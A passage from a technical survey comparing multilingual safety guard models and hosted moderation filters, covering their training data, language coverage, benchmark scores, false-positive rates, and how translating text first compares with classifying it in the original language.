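| 8B | Both | 83.4 | 73.9 | 77.3 |
| 0.5B | Translated | 82.2 | 70.0 | 74.8 |
| 0.5B | Real | 59.4 | 65.1 | 72.2 |
| 0.5B | Both | 80.1 | 70.4 | 78.8 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that the combination is the most robust, which seems right for the smallest model. The two larger models did at least as well on the outside tests when trained only on real conversations, with less than a third as many samples. This partly supports the argument about slang, since the real conversations are the only data that people wrote in their own languages. But Kumar and colleagues note that the outside tests somewhat resemble the real conversations, and the recall column does not count false alarms. They also ran each evaluation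 only once, so differences of a point or less mean little.

The 20-point drop on PolyGuard's own test set is much clearer. A good part of the headline score seems to depend on training on data from the same source.

When Kumar and colleagues removed poor translations from the training data, the 7B model got worse on most test sets, while the 8B model improved. A guard model that classifies in the original language is trained on many examples of each kind of harm, so it can probably tolerate some that are poorly translated.

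### One base model, trained on one language or nine

*PolyGuard* compares guards that differ in many ways at once. *CultureGuard* comes closer to a controlled experiment. NVIDIA had already fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on an English safety dataset. *CultureGuard* fine-tuned the same base model on that dataset plus translations into Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Thai, then made further additions one at a time.

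The table shows average F1 over the same eight tests, first for all the languages together and then for English alone.

| Training data | All languages | English |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 64.2 | 85.9 |
| With translations into eight languages | 81.7 | 85.9 |
| With examples adapted to each culture | 82.8 | 86.3 |
| With synthetic jailbreak examples | 83.1 | 86.7 |
| With stricter quality filtering | 84.2 | 86.7 |

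Training on translated examples raised the average score by more than 17 points. On the team's own test prompts, the guard trained only on English scored 86.3 in English and averaged 61.1 in the other eight languages. Training on translated data raised those scores to 86.6 and 84.6, narrowing the gap from 25 points to two.

The multilingual guard also trained on several times as many examples, which could have helped by itself. But the extra volume was probably not the main reason for the gain, because the guard's English scores did not rise. The gain was also large on several tests that the team did not create, including RTP-LX, where the average rose from 66.5 to 90.4.

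Machine translation carries over American or British references that may mean little elsewhere, so the team also adapted examples to each target culture. A language model first separated English examples that are equally relevant everywhere, such as "What steps should I take to rob a house?", from those tied to a particular region or group. A second model then rewrote the culturally specific ones, changing names, food, festivals or the group concerned, with the aim of keeping the intent. For example, a request for jokes about Jews, which might not be typical in India, became a request for jokes about Sikhs.

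Four models classified each rewritten example as safe or unsafe, and the team kept the example only if the majority agreed with its original label. The team then translated the examples. In addition to its back-translation check, it used a language model to grade each translation and removed those that scored below 3.5 out of 5.

Cultural adaptation raised the overall average by only 1.1 points. Most of the gain came from two of the eight tests, and on one of them, PolyGuard's prompts, the English score rose almost as much as the average. Better knowledge of other cultures is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. The method is also limited because the rewriting happens in English, before translation, so it can swap a festival or a surname but can't supply slang that has no English form. The team acknowledges that some rewrites were superficial and others changed nothing.

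### Training on thirteen languages to cover a hundred

*CultureGuard* also varied the number of training languages and tested each guard on 17 languages, including some it had not been trained on. Average F1 on the paper's own test prompts was 79.1 with two training languages and 84.3 with four, then rose only slightly, to 85.0 with nine and 85.3 with twelve. On PolyGuard's prompts, it rose from 70.7 with two languages to 78.6 with four, then hardly changed.

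*CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) relies much more heavily on transfer. Its guard is meant for 100 languages, but Bansal and Mishra trained it on only 13. It uses XLM-R, the multilingual encoder compared with translate-test earlier, in versions of 279 million and 560 million parameters.

To choose the languages, Bansal and Mishra translated a set of harmful prompts into all 100 languages and ran the translations through XLM-R, which turns each sentence into a list of numbers. They averaged the lists for each language to get one point per language, then used k-means, a standard clustering method, to sort the languages into eight groups with nearby points. They picked one or two languages with plenty of data from each group, such as Hindi from the Indic group. They then translated a safety dataset of about 30,000 English samples into the chosen languages and trained the whole model on the result.

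They tested it on 11 low-resource languages that were not used in the safety training, including Hausa, Pashto, Javanese and Icelandic. Over six test sets, the larger model's average F1 was 84.8 in these languages, compared with 86.3 in English. Its lowest score was 82.6, in Icelandic. The model had not been trained on French, Italian or Portuguese either, but in those languages it matched the half-billion-parameter PolyGuard, which had been trained on them.

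Bansal and Mishra compared transfer with direct training in two languages. In Assamese, a model trained only on Hindi scored 83.9, against 84.7 for one trained on Assamese. In Sindhi, the Hindi model scored 86.1, against 85.6 for one trained on Sindhi. Hindi may have an advantage here because XLM-R works better in Hindi and because translators handle it better, which makes its training examples cleaner.

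The choice of language group mattered less than the method might suggest. A model trained on Hindi beat one trained on Chinese by 3.6 points on Indic languages, while the Chinese-trained model did better by less than one point on East and Southeast Asian languages. Training on both languages worked best for both groups, which fits *CultureGuard*'s finding that a few varied languages bring most of the benefit.

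These scores probably make transfer look better than it is. Some of the six test sets, such as StrongReject and RedTeam2K, contain only harmful prompts, so they don't measure false alarms. JBB-Behaviors has equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, and a guard that flagged all of them would score 66.7. The larger CREST model averaged 73.7 on it across the 11 languages and scored 78.1 in English. All the non-English versions of the test sets are also machine translations. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, which was not translated from English, the larger model scored only 56.8, while the 7B PolyGuard scored 75.7.

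*IndicGuard* found a larger drop. Macro F1 on six languages held out of training, including Maithili, Nepali and Sanskrit, was about 4% to 8% lower than on the training languages. Expressions tied to a particular culture transferred worst. CREST's base model, XLM-R, had already learned from ordinary text in all 100 of CREST's languages, so the results don't show how well transfer works for a language the base model has never encountered.

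### What each added language costs

The main objection to native guards is that all the languages must share the limited capacity of a model of fixed size. Adding a few languages may improve performance in all of them, but adding more can reduce it in each one. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality.

Rahbar (2026), in *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization*, trained a model of only 1.49 million parameters to turn informal spellings such as "tmrw" into standard ones. Rahbar varied the training data from one to twelve languages or language mixtures and measured how much of the needed correction the model achieved. The average score over ten of them peaked at 0.316 with two and fell to 0.191 with all twelve, a loss of about 40%. The English score fell from 0.384 when the model was trained on English alone to 0.088. When Rahbar held the total amount of training data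 constant, the average fell by about 52%.

That model was thousands of times smaller than most guards and had no earlier training. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured the effect in language models of up to 8 billion parameters. They fitted this formula to the loss, or prediction error, in a given language:

L = L∞ + A·K^φ ÷ N^α + B·K^ψ ÷ D^β

K is the number of training languages, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training text per language. L∞ is the error that would remain with unlimited model size and data, and the other letters are constants. The middle term represents limited model size. The estimate for φ is 0.11, so quadrupling the languages without enlarging the model raises that term by about 16% (4^0.11 ≈ 1.16). The last term represents limited data. Its exponent ψ is −0.04, so the same change cuts that term by about 5%, because training on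 one language improves performance in others.

To quadruple the number of languages without losing performance in any of them, a developer would need a model about 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total, which is about a third less text per language. Longpre and colleagues describe this "curse of multilinguality" as mild.

In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) found even less of a problem. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 25 to 400 languages besides English, keeping English at 40% of the text. English accuracy on their benchmarks was 50.1% with 25 other languages and 49.6% with 400, a difference well within the margin of error. They attribute the losses seen elsewhere more to limited model size and noisy data from low-resource languages than to the number of languages.

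However, English was well protected in that experiment, and a language with a shrinking share of the data could do worse. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), a study of models that use only part of their network for each token, warns that individual languages can lose quality even when the average is stable. This loss may not be inevitable in theory. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that a model's internal representations can stay well organised even if their capacity grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages, but in its experiments quality still fell as languages were added.

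All of this concerns training a language model from scratch. Guard developers start from a base model that has already been through most of that training, and they add one fairly narrow skill. *CultureGuard* kept the model size fixed at 8 billion parameters, and adding eight languages did not change the English average. Increasing the number of training languages to twelve did not lower the overall results either.

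*HaloGuard 1.0* did lose English recall when its developers first merged 46 languages, probably because safe translated examples had grown to about 66% of the data, which taught the guard to flag less. They then limited how many examples each language could contribute and protected the English ones from removal. An earlier design flagged too much because the developers had translated only harmful examples. That guard learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger, and it rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe.

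Translate-first pipelines face the same competition between languages inside the translator, as X-Guard's developers suspected of theirs.

The objection is strongest for small guard models. On RTP-LX, the half-billion-parameter PolyGuard outscored the 7B version in English, 92.3 to 91.3, but trailed it by almost 12 points in other languages. On MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in several languages, the two were again level in English, but the smaller model was about 13 points behind in other languages. An operator that picks the small model for its speed would see little sign of this gap in English tests.

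## Multilingual guard models and services released since 2024

An operator that doesn't want to translate can download a multilingual guard model or pay for a hosted filter. Most of the downloadable models are meant for many languages. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) presents one from NVIDIA that covers 12 languages. Others focus on one region. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard trained for ten African languages and English. In the table, B stands for billions of parameters.

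| Model | Maker | Released | Size | Trained on | Claimed | Checks | Licence or release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Meta | July 2024 | 8B | 8 languages | 8 | Prompts, responses | Llama community licence |
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | April 2025 | 12B | 8 languages | 8 | Prompts, responses, images | Llama community licence |
| Qwen3Guard | Qwen Team, Alibaba | September 2025 | 0.6B, 4B, 8B | Original data plus translations into 15 languages | 119 | Prompts, responses | Apache 2.0 |
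| SingGuard | Ant Group | June 2026 | 2B, 4B, 8B | Chinese, English and others | Multilingual | Prompts, responses, images | Public code |
| HaloGuard 1.0 | Astroware AI | July 2026 | 0.8B, 4B | 46 languages | 46 | Prompts | Open weights |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | NVIDIA | By July 2026 | 4B | 12 languages | 12 | Prompts, responses, images | Open weights, permissive licence |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | Astroware AI | November 2026 | 0.8B | English, or 17 languages in the Poly version | Same | Responses | Open weights |
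| IndicGuard | L3Cube Labs | June 2026 | 4B | 10 Indic languages, English | 11 | Prompts, responses | Public model and data |
| AfriGuard | Masakhane, Saarland University and others | October 2026 | 0.27B | 10 African languages, English | 11 | Prompts | Public model and data |

### Languages claimed, trained on and tested

A claimed language is one that a guard model's maker says the model supports. The model may not have been trained on labelled safety examples in that language, and its performance in it may be untested.

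The gap between supported languages and those with safety data is widest for Qwen3Guard. Its base model, Qwen3, was trained on ordinary text in 119 languages and dialects, but the Qwen Team translated the safety examples into only 15 languages. For most of the 119, the guard therefore has to rely on safety training in other languages. PolyGuard's test set, PolyGuardPrompts, covers 17 languages.

Guard models can work reasonably well in languages left out of their training. *IndicGuard* found this in six languages, although F1 for prompts was as low as 75.3 in Konkani. Singh and colleagues report that Nemotron also performed well in Vietnamese and Russian, which were not among its 12 languages. But those languages have a fair amount of text online or close relatives in the training data. Wolof has far less text online. Azime and colleagues cite a large web collection that holds about 5 megabytes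 of Wolof and 2,400 megabytes of Swahili.

Training on a language does not guarantee that a guard model will work well in it either. HaloGuard 2.0-Poly was trained on responses in all 17 languages of PolyGuardPrompts, and Lenin and colleagues break down its results on that test. All figures except F1 are percentages.

| Languages | Harmful responses missed | Safe responses flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
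| English | 4.6 | 4.7 | 87.1 |
| Ten other European languages | 5.8 | 5.2 | 85.5 |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 7.5 | 6.0 | 83.1 |
| Arabic | 7.4 | 6.2 | 82.7 |
| Thai | 12.0 | 10.0 | 73.9 |
| Hindi | 22.2 | 12.8 | 64.2 |

The overall F1 of 83.1 is misleading for a Hindi-language service, because the guard misses almost five times as many harmful responses in Hindi as in English and flags nearly three times as many safe ones. Its small size may be part of the reason, since the smallest PolyGuard's performance also dropped much more outside English than the larger one's did.

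The most useful figures a developer can publish are recall and the false-positive rate for each language. Readers can infer little about performance in Hindi from an average over 17 languages, eleven of them European, and even less from a claim that a model supports 119 languages.

### How Qwen3Guard's strict and loose settings work

Qwen3Guard comes in two versions, both available in the same three sizes. "Gen" reads a complete prompt or response and writes its verdict as text. "Stream" scores a response while the chat model is still producing it.

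Their training data contains more than 1.19 million examples, of which 58.8% are responses. Training the Stream version also required labels for where in a response the harm began. According to Lenin and colleagues, the Qwen Team cut each unsafe response at successive points and had a model continue it from each one. The team then looked for the earliest point from which most continuations were unsafe, and had a language model confirm it. Judging responses early reduces accuracy somewhat. On PolyGuardPrompts responses, the 4B Gen model scored 78.1 and the 4B Stream model 75.5. For the smallest size, the scores were 74.2 and 70.6.

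Unlike most guards, Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", meant for content that one service would allow and another would block. To find such content, the Qwen Team trained some models to flag more content and others to flag less, then labelled an example controversial when the two kinds classified it differently.

The operator treats "controversial" as unsafe in the strict setting and as safe in the loose one. Both settings use the same model and output, so the operator can switch between them without retraining, and could be strict about self-harm but loose about politics.

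Neither the loose nor the strict setting is better on every test. *SingGuard* compares them for the 8B model on several English tests. Switching from loose to strict raised F1 from 61.9 to 79.6 on SorryBench, a set of requests that a chatbot should refuse, but lowered it from 79.6 to 68.0 on OpenAI's Moderation set. The people who labelled the two datasets evidently had different standards for what counts as unsafe.

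### One guard, two multilingual test sets

The choice of setting matters even more in the multilingual results. Qwen3Guard-8B was in its loose setting when its F1 fell from 84 on PolyGuardPrompts to 52 on RTP-LX, as mentioned earlier. Someone who saw only the PolyGuardPrompts score would think it a good filter, but would probably reject it if they had seen only the RTP-LX score.

The two sets contain different kinds of harm. PolyGuardPrompts consists mostly of requests to a chatbot, many of them for dangerous help, while RTP-LX contains toxic text such as insults, slurs and attacks on people's identity. A guard can be good at detecting requests for malware and still score a crude insult as borderline. Lenin and colleagues left RTP-LX out of their own tests because HaloGuard's rules classify a rude response as safe if it gives no dangerous help.

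*SingGuard* doesn't report the share of unsafe prompts in each set or each guard's false-positive rate, but both can be calculated from the accuracy, precision, recall and F1 scores it gives. Unsafe prompts make up about 43% of PolyGuardPrompts and 75% of RTP-LX. The last column below gives the false-positive rates, and the bottom row shows what a filter would score if it flagged every prompt.

| Guard | F1, PolyGuardPrompts | F1, RTP-LX | Recall, RTP-LX | False-positive rate, RTP-LX |
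|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 84.1 | 52.0 | 35.4 | 3 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 87.8 | 86.4 | 83.2 | 29 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 72.3 | 45.0 | 29.4 | 4 |
| Granite Guardian | 79.9 | 87.5 | 93.2 | 60 |
| SingGuard 8B | 88.0 | 89.4 | 86.0 | 19 |
| Flag everything | 60 | 86 | 100 | 100 |

The strict setting seems to correct Qwen3Guard's poor performance on RTP-LX, raising its F1 by 34 points. It counts prompts labelled "controversial" as unsafe, while the loose setting counts them as safe. Recall rises from 35% to 83%, so the guard had labelled almost half of the unsafe prompts "controversial".

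But the false-positive rate also rises, from about 3% to 29%. Three quarters of the prompts in RTP-LX are unsafe, so F1 on this set barely penalizes false alarms. A filter that flagged every prompt would get an F1 of 86, almost the same as Qwen3Guard in its strict setting. IBM's Granite Guardian has the second-highest F1 in *SingGuard*'s RTP-LX prompt results even though it flagged about 60% of the safe prompts.

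The responses in RTP-LX are even more lopsided, with about 95% of them unsafe. Granite Guardian had the highest F1, 97.3, but flagging every response would score the same, and the model's precision and recall suggest that it flagged nearly all of them. *SingGuard* attributes the score to a bias towards "unsafe".

PolyGuardPrompts gives a more realistic picture of the strict setting, which raises recall there from 75% to 87% and the false-positive rate from about 3% to 9%. If the same rates held for 1,000 messages, 30 of them unsafe, the operator would catch three or four more unsafe messages and wrongly flag about 56 more safe ones. That might be acceptable for a children's service, but probably not for a general assistant unless a second check followed.

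Scores on the same test set vary with who ran the test. Llama Guard 3 scored 65.7 on PolyGuardPrompts responses in Kumar and colleagues' own evaluation and 72.0 in *SingGuard*'s. WildGuard, an English guard, scored 63.5 in the Qwen Team's evaluation and 50.5 in *SingGuard*'s. Such gaps can arise when evaluators word the instructions differently, handle malformed answers differently or count different examples. When two guards' scores come from different papers, a lead of two or three points is therefore very weak evidence that one guard is better.

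### How the newer general guards differ

The best guards perform about equally well on multilingual prompts. On PolyGuardPrompts, SingGuard 8B and HaloGuard 1.0 4B both score 88.0, Qwen3Guard 8B scores 87.8 in its strict setting, and PolyGuard 7B scores 87.1. The 0.8B version of HaloGuard scores 86.1. The guards' other features are probably a better basis for choosing among them.

Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and can check images. Although it is newer and larger than Llama Guard 3, it scored lower on PolyGuardPrompts responses, 53.4 versus 65.7, in results that Lenin and colleagues collected. It also scored lower on prompts, though those two scores come from slightly different versions of the test.

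SingGuard's main selling point is that the operator writes the rules. The guard receives them in plain language with each message and checks the message against them. For example, a bank could forbid specific investment advice, or a service could follow different rules in different countries. The training data for this pairs the same message with several sets of rules, so the correct answer depends on the rules supplied.

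*SingGuard* tested its guard on messages that are normally fine but broke a newly added rule. In its most careful mode, which goes through the rules one at a time, the guard caught only 57% of these messages, compared with 38% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general vision-language model of the same size. Over all four kinds of rule change, accuracy was 74% for SingGuard and 65% for the general model. These results aren't broken down by language, so they don't show how well the guard applies an English rule to a Thai message.

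Nemotron also accepts custom rules. It is a 4B model, built on Google's Gemma 3, that checks text, images and responses. Its developers labelled pictures with English text by hand and translated the text into the other languages. They added NVIDIA's existing multilingual safety data, and included harmless documents, charts and diagrams to reduce false alarms.

Singh and colleagues compared it with Qwen3Guard, the strongest text-only baseline in their tests.

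| Test | Nemotron 3.5 | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, three English sets | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Responses, three English sets | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Prompts, seven multilingual sets | 0.854 | 0.853 |
| Responses, two multilingual sets | 0.847 | 0.817 |

Nemotron scores lower than Qwen3Guard in English, about the same on multilingual prompts and higher on multilingual responses. The result on responses rests on only two test sets, one of which is a multilingual version of NVIDIA's own Aegis data. Nemotron takes its harm categories from Aegis, so that set may well favour it. Nemotron can also check images, which Qwen3Guard cannot. It wrongly flagged 3.0% of harmless images and documents, mainly scanned forms and similar documents, because they can look like private data.

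HaloGuard 1.0 checks prompts, and HaloGuard 2.0 checks responses. Version 2.0 was harder to train. Lenin and colleagues found that their first attempt had largely learned to classify the prompt and ignore the response. Almost 98% of the harmful responses in its training data were harmful from the first token, so the prompt alone was usually enough to predict the label.

The evidence came from 332 pairs of responses, each with one harmful and one safe response to the same prompt. The guard flagged both responses in 46% of pairs, neither in 40%, and only the harmful one in 14%. It never flagged only the safe one, which would have happened sometimes if its errors came from misjudging the responses.

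To correct this, they generated about 106,000 more responses, pairing every safe answer with a harmful counterpart, and trained a copy of the guard on them. They then averaged the weights of the original and the copy. False alarms fell by 38%, and average F1 on six English tests rose from 72.8 to 83.6, level with the larger Qwen3Guard models, at least five times the size.

The same fault could easily affect guards in any language. A service with this fault would block an appropriate refusal, or a helpful answer about medication, because the question sounded dangerous.

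For the Poly version, Lenin and colleagues started from about 1.06 million responses in PolyGuard's training data and then made a similar correction. F1 on PolyGuardPrompts rose from 64.9 to 83.1, mostly because missed harmful responses fell from 1,531 to 360. None of the test's prompt–response pairs appears in the original multilingual training data, but the corrective examples were built around the guard's failures on PolyGuardPrompts itself. Its five-point lead over the best Qwen3Guard is therefore likely to shrink on other text.

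The Poly version misses 7.5% of harmful responses and flags 6.1% of safe ones. In realistic traffic, where perhaps 30 of every 1,000 responses are harmful, it would catch about 28 of them and wrongly stop about 59 safe ones.

All of these guards run as separate models. *PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, instead adds a small classifier to the chat model itself. The classifier estimates risk from the chat model's internal representations of the text. With a 9B chat model, it averaged an F1 of 0.836 on tests of text prompts, close to Qwen3Guard's score. Such a guard is attractive for other languages because it can draw on whatever the chat model has learned of them. But it needs access to the model's internals, so operators that rent a closed model can't use it.

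### What regional guards gain in India

A regional guard covers fewer languages in order to do better in the ones its users speak. IndicGuard's developers used Google Translate to translate the NVIDIA safety dataset from *CultureGuard* into ten Indic languages. This gave about 25,000 training examples per language, covering general harms, harms tied to Indian culture, and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). They trained the 4B version of Gemma 3 on these examples and tested it on 1,964 examples per language.

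The only comparison is with CultureGuard, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on Hindi but on none of the other nine languages. The table gives F1 scores for prompts.

| Language | IndicGuard | CultureGuard | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.1 | 86.0 | 3.1 |
| Hindi | 88.7 | 83.1 | 5.6 |
| Marathi | 88.6 | 82.8 | 5.8 |
| Bengali | 87.8 | 82.5 | 5.3 |
| Tamil | 87.2 | 81.8 | 5.4 |
| Urdu | 87.4 | 80.2 | 7.2 |
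| Malayalam | 87.4 | 78.9 | 8.5 |
| Average of all ten Indic languages | 88.0 | 81.4 | 6.5 |

The gain is real on this test, and a model half the size achieved it. But IndicGuard also gained three points in English, where regional training shouldn't help much. Part of its advantage must therefore come from something else, perhaps the newer base model or training data prepared in the same way as the test. That leaves a gain of roughly three or four points specific to the Indic languages. The gain in Hindi, which CultureGuard already covered, is also nearly as large as in most of the other Indic languages.

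Jailbreaks show the clearest benefit. In English, the two guards were level on them, at about 95. In Malayalam, IndicGuard scored 91.6 and CultureGuard 82.4. (The comparison for responses is harder to trust. CultureGuard's scores on the full test are identical, to four decimal places, to its scores on a test without jailbreaks.)

All of the non-English test data is also machine-translated, although the culture-related part was translated from Hindi rather than English. A guard that does well on this data may still misclassify text written by people in Chennai or Lahore.

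*IndicGuard* also claims that the guard never flags harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a computer process. It bases this on a 0% error rate on the safe prompts in XSTest, a set built to catch that mistake. But the published percentages are consistent only if just one of the 450 prompts counted as safe. The standard XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, and the guard flagged 58.4% of the total, or about 263. If the developers used the standard set, at least 63 of the flagged prompts were safe, a false-positive rate of at least 25%. Operators should measure the false-positive rate before relying on the guard.

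### What regional guards gain in Africa

AfriGuard offers a better test than IndicGuard but provides less evidence about the gain. It covers Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. Azime and colleagues used the language model Grok 3 to invent situations specific to each country, such as a fake fundraising campaign in the name of a UN agency for refugees in Goma. For each situation, the model wrote two safe and two unsafe prompts. The safe ones might ask how to register a charity in Goma, and the unsafe ones might ask for the scam email. Because both kinds of prompt share a situation, a guard can't do well by treating every mention of refugees and money as suspicious.

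The test has about 1,000 prompts per language, based on situations that don't occur in the training data. Google Translate produced the African-language versions, and native speakers corrected them. Three native speakers per language labelled each prompt, and all three agreed on 98.8% of the prompts.

General-purpose guards did badly in the African languages, where nearly half of those tested scored an F1 of 53.1% or less. Flipping a coin would score about 50%, since half of the prompts are unsafe. Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harm, while the other guards tended to flag too much. Annotators agreed almost perfectly, which suggests that the prompts were fairly clear-cut and makes these results look worse.

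Azime and colleagues trained their own guard on this data and additional English prompts about situations in some 40 countries. They started from AfroXLMR, an encoder adapted to African languages. The guard has 270 million parameters, about one thirty-third the size of Google's ShieldGemma 9B guard, and they describe its performance as competitive. Its small size is useful for running a filter on cheap hardware. However, ShieldGemma 9B averaged only 53.1%, so being competitive with it is a modest achievement in accuracy.

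The 43.9% improvement in the paper's summary is for another model, which detects whether a chatbot has refused a request. Its F1 score was over 90, compared with less than 70 for an existing detector that was not trained on African languages.

The highest-scoring open model was AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, a general chat model with extra training on African languages. It reached 90.6% when simply asked whether each prompt was safe. Knowing the language well seems to have mattered more here than being built as a guard. The data also helped chat models. Training Tiny Aya Earth, a small multilingual model, on examples of good answers and refusals raised its F1 at detecting unsafe prompts in the African languages from 75.5% to 86.8%.

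### Hosted services

Operators don't have to run hosted filters themselves, but the makers of these filters publish less about them. OpenAI launched its "omni-moderation" model in September 2024 and reported that it beat its predecessor in 98% of the 40 languages tested, with some of the largest gains in Telugu, Bengali and Marathi. These were relative improvements, so an operator can't work out from them how much harmful content in Telugu the service still misses.

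According to its documentation, Microsoft trained and tested the main text filters in Azure AI Content Safety in eight languages: Chinese, English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Portuguese and Spanish. The filters may work in other languages, with varying quality, and Microsoft advises customers to run their own tests. Google also lists the tested languages for Model Armor, its filter for prompts and responses, and warns that results in other languages may vary. Amazon's documentation for Bedrock Guardrails makes a similar distinction, as described earlier.

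Mistral launched its moderation service in November 2024 and named eleven languages it had trained on, including Arabic, Korean and Russian. It described the model as natively multilingual, which suggests that the service classifies the original text. The other four companies have said little about whether they translate internally. An operator using one of these services may not know whether the service translates text before classifying it.

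A general hosted model can also classify prompts. In *SingGuard*'s tests, GPT-5.1 scored 78.8 on PolyGuardPrompts, well below the best guards, and caught only 45% of the unsafe prompts in RTP-LX. On the African prompts, however, Azime and colleagues found that newer closed models generally did well and made far fewer errors of both kinds than the guards. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was an exception and scored about 15 points lower in the African languages than on the same prompts in English.

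## Accuracy when the two designs are compared directly

Most tests of guard models give every guard the same original-language text, so they can't show whether an English guard with a translator would have done better. *Translate, then Detect* (Bell, Sánchez and colleagues, November 2025) compares both designs on the same messages in 17 languages. It covers toxic comments, such as insults and hate speech, rather than requests to a chatbot.

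### How the 17-language comparison worked

Bell and colleagues used ten existing datasets, ranging from 500 Hebrew texts to 21,000 Portuguese ones. They accepted only text that people had written and labelled, so the datasets contain users' own slang and spelling mistakes. Most guard tests are weaker in this respect because their non-English text is translated from English.

The study built 27 pipelines from five translation systems and nine toxicity detectors. The translators were GPT-4o, Gemma 3 4B, NLLB, Llama 3.1 8B and a version of that Llama model with extra training in translation. Eight of the detectors were small open classifiers similar in type to XLM-R. The ninth was Llama 3.1 8B, prompted to say whether a text was toxic.

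A direct classifier's performance depends heavily on its training data, so the study separates two cases. A matched classifier was trained on data from the same source as the test data, for example French social media posts for both. An out-of-distribution classifier was trained on something else, such as another kind of text or another language. Few languages have a matched classifier, so an operator that classifies the original text usually has to rely on an out-of-distribution one.

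The table gives the AUC of the best pipeline of each kind, with languages ordered by their number of documents in FineWeb-2, a large collection of web text.

| Language | Web documents (millions) | Direct, out-of-distribution | Direct, matched | Translate-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 0.3 | – | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Kannada | 2.3 | 0.42 | – | 0.45 |
| Telugu | 2.8 | 0.43 | – | 0.49 |
| Malayalam | 3.4 | 0.38 | – | 0.45 |
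| Tamil | 5.5 | 0.42 | – | 0.44 |
| Hebrew | 13.6 | 0.44 | – | 0.44 |
| Hindi | 20.6 | 0.46 | – | 0.44 |
| Thai | 35.9 | 0.57 | – | 0.67 |
| Ukrainian | 47.6 | 0.64 | – | 0.85 |
| Arabic | 57.8 | 0.92 | – | 0.89 |
| Turkish | 88.8 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Portuguese | 189.9 | 0.69 | – | 0.79 |
| Italian | 219.1 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| French | 332.6 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Spanish | 405.6 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
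| German | 427.7 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Russian | 605.5 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Translating first was more accurate than using out-of-distribution classifiers in 13 of 16 languages. The exceptions were Arabic, Hindi and Hebrew, though the two methods nearly tied in Hebrew. Some of the leads were large. In Ukrainian, direct classification scored the toxic comment higher than the harmless one in 64% of pairs, compared with 85% after translation.

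Translation beat matched classifiers in only three of seven languages (Amharic, German and Turkish). Its score was within 0.02 of theirs in every language except Amharic, where it was far ahead, and Russian, where it was well behind. That is a good result for a method that needs no labelled data in the original language, but the English classifier often had some matching data too. The Spanish, French, Italian and Turkish tests come from Jigsaw, a series of public toxicity datasets. The English classifier in the best pipeline for all four was trained on Jigsaw's English comments, so it had probably learned a similar definition of "toxic".

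The Amharic AUC of 0.99 is hard to believe. It is the highest in the table, yet Amharic has by far the least web text of the 17 languages, and its best pipeline used the 8-billion-parameter Llama as the translator. Bell and colleagues don't explain the score.

### Picking the best pipeline afterwards

Each score in the table comes from the pipeline that did best on the test itself, and there were many more translate-first pipelines to choose from. Four of the small classifiers supported English, and each could be paired with any of the five translators, giving up to 20 translate-first pipelines per language. For direct classification, only one to three out-of-distribution classifiers supported each language. In Thai, for example, the only one was a small DistilBERT model that nominally covers 102 languages.

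For a fairer comparison, Bell and colleagues repeated the test with that DistilBERT model as the classifier in both designs. Translation still won in 12 of 16 languages, so a wider choice of classifiers doesn't explain most of its wins. However, the researchers again picked the best translator for each language.

An operator without labelled data in the language couldn't choose a pipeline this way, because they couldn't test which of the 20 works best. GPT-4o would be a reasonable guess for the translator, since it was the best one in nine languages. NLLB, the conventional translation system, was never in the winning pipeline.

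Translation's large lead in Ukrainian may be partly due to a missing comparison. One of the eight classifiers supports Ukrainian and was trained on TextDetox, the collection the Ukrainian test comes from, but the published results give no matched score for it. The only classifier listed against translation in Ukrainian is the DistilBERT model.

### Six languages where both designs scored below chance

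In Hebrew, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, the best translation pipeline and the best original-language pipeline both had an AUC below 0.5. This is worse than chance, since toxic comments tended to get lower scores than harmless ones. Four of translation's 13 wins were in these languages.

Chance is unlikely to explain this result, at least in the five Indian languages, which have more than 5,000 comments each. A classifier that simply couldn't read Kannada wouldn't produce it either, because its scores would be roughly random and its AUC close to 0.5.

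The components of the best translate-first pipelines are also odd. In these six languages, the best one always used the DistilBERT classifier and never GPT-4o. In the other eleven, it never used DistilBERT and usually used GPT-4o. The labels for the datasets in these six languages may have been read the wrong way round, with "toxic" counted as "harmless", which would give the weakest pipeline the highest score. If so, the six rows do not show which design is better. Bell and colleagues do not discuss the low scores, so this explanation is only a guess.

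Leaving these languages out strengthens the case for translating, which then does better in nine of the ten remaining languages, usually by about 0.1. However, those ten all have plenty of web text, and the comparison now excludes most low-resource languages, where labelled data is scarcest.

### Does translation help least where data is scarcest?

Bell and colleagues also looked at when translating helps most. They used one English classifier for all the translations and the DistilBERT model for all the originals, then subtracted the direct AUC from the translate-first AUC. The difference was larger for languages with more web text, with all four translators. It was also larger when an automatic scoring model rated the English translations higher. NLLB's results depended more on both factors than the language models' did.

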